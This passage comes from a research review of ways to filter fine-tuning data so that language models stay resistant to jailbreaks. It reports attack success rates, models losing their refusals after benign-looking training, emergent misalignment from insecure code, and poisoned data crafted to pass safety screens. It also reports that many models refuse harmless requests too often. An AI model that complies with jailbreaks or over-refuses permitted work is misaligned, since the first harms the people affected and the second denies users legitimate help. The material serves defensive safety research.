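Filtering helped less on Dolly. Llama 3.1's rate on DirectHarm4 was 80.5% without a filter and still 47.0% with DataShield, four times the original rate. The Dolly results also seem to contain a mistake, because two rows for Qwen2.5 are identical to two rows for Llama 3.

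The experiment did not include a model trained after examples were removed at random. Models trained on filtered data saw only 8,000 examples, so some of the improvement could come from training on fewer examples. The filters all removed the same amount of data but led to very different results, which suggests that the choice of examples matters too. The researchers also did not measure whether the models trained on filtered data remained good at ordinary tasks.

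That second gap matters for one of their most striking results. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca, its attack success rate fell from 12.8% to 1.5%. The lowest-scoring examples they print are from Dolly, not Alpaca, and have short factual replies, such as a statement that cats don't have wings. A model trained only on replies like these might be safer partly because it had become less helpful.

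### Removing a fifth of a million examples

Reddy and colleagues filled both gaps in a much larger experiment. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data selection, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They compared the gradient of each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning collection, with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe replies from another dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched best, about 188,000, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

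They sorted the unsafe replies into groups by gradient and compared each training example with the nearest group, because different kinds of harm may push a model in different directions. Unlike He and colleagues, they did not subtract each example's similarity to safe replies.

The researchers fine-tuned four models three times each on several versions of the data. One version left out a random 20% of the examples. For another, they had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 rate how unsafe each example was from 0 to 5, then removed the 20% rated most unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate when a program adds a string of characters, chosen to make the model comply, to each harmful request.

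| Training data | Qwen 3 (1.7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Olmo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Worst 20% by language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Worst 20% by He and colleagues' rule | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate with every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is a relative figure for Qwen 3. Its rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. Random removal did not make the three small models safer, so having less data can't by itself explain their improvement. For the larger Llama, random removal accounts for two points of the 4.7-point improvement.

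SafeTulu's advantage over the language-model judge is clear for Qwen 3 and the small Llama. For the other two models, the advantages are five points and less than two points, and with three runs each, these differences could be due to chance.

The researchers also used an attack closer to real conversation, which begins with harmless questions and leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. SafeTulu again had the lowest attack success rate with all four models, but the improvement over the full data was only three to seven points, and at least 36% of the attacks still succeeded.

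### Was the language-model judge a fair comparison?

To see how the amount removed affects the result, Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with the small Llama model.

| Share removed | Language-model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the two filters performed about equally well. The gradient filter's large advantage appeared only at 20%, the share used in the main experiment. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge runs out of harmful examples at about 10% and then starts removing useful ones.

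The judge may have run out of examples scoring above 0 even earlier. Its scores are whole numbers, and when examples tied at the cut-off, the researchers chose among them at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of the collection, including maths, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues take this uniform rate as a sign that a judge of content can't tell such examples apart. But random choice among examples that all scored 0 would produce the same pattern. If that is what happened, only about 5% of the collection scored above 0, and nearly three-quarters of the judge's removals were random.

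Once the openly unsafe examples are gone, the gradient filter can therefore find something that the judge can't. A developer who wants to remove only a few per cent of the data has much less reason to prefer the gradient filter.

Both filters made the model less safe again when they removed 40% of the examples. Tulu 3 includes examples that teach a model to refuse, and a strict filter deletes some of them. Even when it removed only 20% of the whole collection, the gradient filter removed about 40% of the examples in two parts intended for safety training. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The filter had no reference set of refusals, so the harmful subject alone may have raised the example's score.

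### Does removal make a model less capable?

In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, training on SafeTulu instead of the full data mostly did not lower the models' scores on mathematics and programming. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 67.5% on school mathematics problems after training on SafeTulu, compared with 68.5% after training on the full data. It scored 41.7% compared with 40.0% on a harder mathematics test, and 55.2% compared with 55.3% on programming. The smaller models' scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Qwen 3 appeared to improve on school mathematics from 52.6% to 58.1%, but its three runs on the full data varied so much that this is weak evidence of improvement.

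A model could also resist attacks by refusing everything, so the researchers measured how often each one refused harmless requests that sound harmful. SafeTulu changed this rate by less than four percentage points, raising it for one model and lowering it for the other three. Models trained on the full data already refused 50–71% of these requests, so all four refused too often with or without the filter.

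Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar result for preference data. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri noticed that OLMo 2 refused harmful requests before training on this data but often complied afterwards if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. They represented this change as a direction in the model's activations and ranked all 378,000 training examples by how closely they matched it.

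Removing the top 30,000 examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, without hurting mathematics or instruction following or increasing refusals of harmless requests. A gradient method and a language-model judge reduced it less, although both did better when the researchers removed only a small number of examples. Reversing the preferences in those examples, the comparison that Epifano cites, reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score.

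Many of the top-ranked examples did not look harmless. The user asked for explicit or mocking content, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused. Twenty language models had written the data, and removing everything from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. It may therefore help developers to check where such data came from before scoring every example.

### What do the dangerous pairs have in common?

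The studies differ on which harmless-looking pairs make a model less safe. He and colleagues found many lists and maths questions among them. In *DataShield*, the highest-scoring examples from Dolly had long replies and were often open questions or requests for ideas, while tasks such as classifying a sentence or finding a fact in a passage scored low. In Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove simple programming tasks, arithmetic word problems, and conversations in which the model's code had failed to run. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in six of eleven parts of the collection.

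The common factor may be that all these examples show an assistant answering immediately, which could reinforce a general habit of complying. Reddy and colleagues propose a similar explanation but stress that their patterns are only suggestive. They did not test whether removing only one type of example, such as those with failed code, made the model safer. The collections, models and scoring methods also differ, so each filter may be detecting something specific to its own setting.

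Some of this supposedly harmless data is also not entirely harmless. One of the high-scoring examples in *DataShield* explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to get out of school. *DataShield* also ranked the Dolly dataset with Llama Guard, which scores examples by their content. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe led to an attack success rate of 82.5%, compared with 91.0% for DataShield's own top 1,000 and 37.0% for a random 1,000.

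Llama Guard was much worse at finding good examples. Training on the 1,000 examples it rated safest gave a rate of 66.8%, higher than training on a random 1,000, while training on DataShield's lowest-scoring 1,000 gave 2.0%. A content filter can find some of the examples that weaken a model, but a low score from the filter does not mean an example is good for safety.

Removal rates also varied by language. In the part of Tulu 3 that consists of real chatbot conversations, Reddy and colleagues' filter removed English examples at 1.46 times the average rate and examples in other major languages at 0.26 to 0.65 times that rate. They suggest this may be because the collection is unusually clean. But the model that computed the gradients had only 0.6 billion parameters and may have represented harm less well in other languages. The researchers did not run the attacks in other languages, so it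 isn't clear which explanation is right.

### What the filters cost

Computing gradients is slow because the program must work backwards through the network for every example. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with standard influence functions and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and the Vector Filter took 57. Jiao and colleagues found that one gradient approximation, DataInf, was much faster than another, EK-FAC.

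The times in *DataShield* are for 10,000 Alpaca examples and Llama 3:

| Filter | Hours | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-aware filter | 0.17 | 1 |
| DataShield | 0.5 | 1 |
| He and colleagues' rule | 3.5 | 1 |
| GradSafe, another gradient method | 6.5 | 1 |
| SEAL | 40 | 2 |

At the same speed, applying the rule from He and colleagues to a collection the size of Tulu 3 would take about two weeks on one processor. Reddy and colleagues finished in 61 minutes on eight faster processors. They used a very small model, worked backwards through only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They also left out the correction H⁻¹ because they only needed to rank the examples.

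Using a small model worked because its rankings were useful for other models, including one 13 times as large. A developer can therefore score a collection once and use the result for several models. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that their ranking cost about $30 in computing time once they had found the direction, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge.

### When the filter has no example of the harm

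Each of these filters needs a reference, such as a set of unsafe replies or a direction for evil, and can easily miss a pair that leads to a kind of harm the reference doesn't cover. The link between the training data and the harm may also be too indirect to detect in advance.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with code that has security flaws. Training on such code, like training on Epifano's bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of harmful answers. The table shows how often a random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% is chance.

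| Model | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 43.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | 55.2% | 60.4% |

For Mistral, the link was strong after fine-tuning had damaged the model but absent before. The scores could help a developer find out why a model had gone wrong, but they would have been useless for cleaning the data beforehand. They also did not transfer reliably between models. When the researchers used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the programs with Mistral's harmful answers, the figure fell to 24.7%, so a filter based on it would have removed secure code more often than insecure code.

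Someone could also design harmful training data to pass a safety screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that data that passes a screen can still misalign a model. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful.
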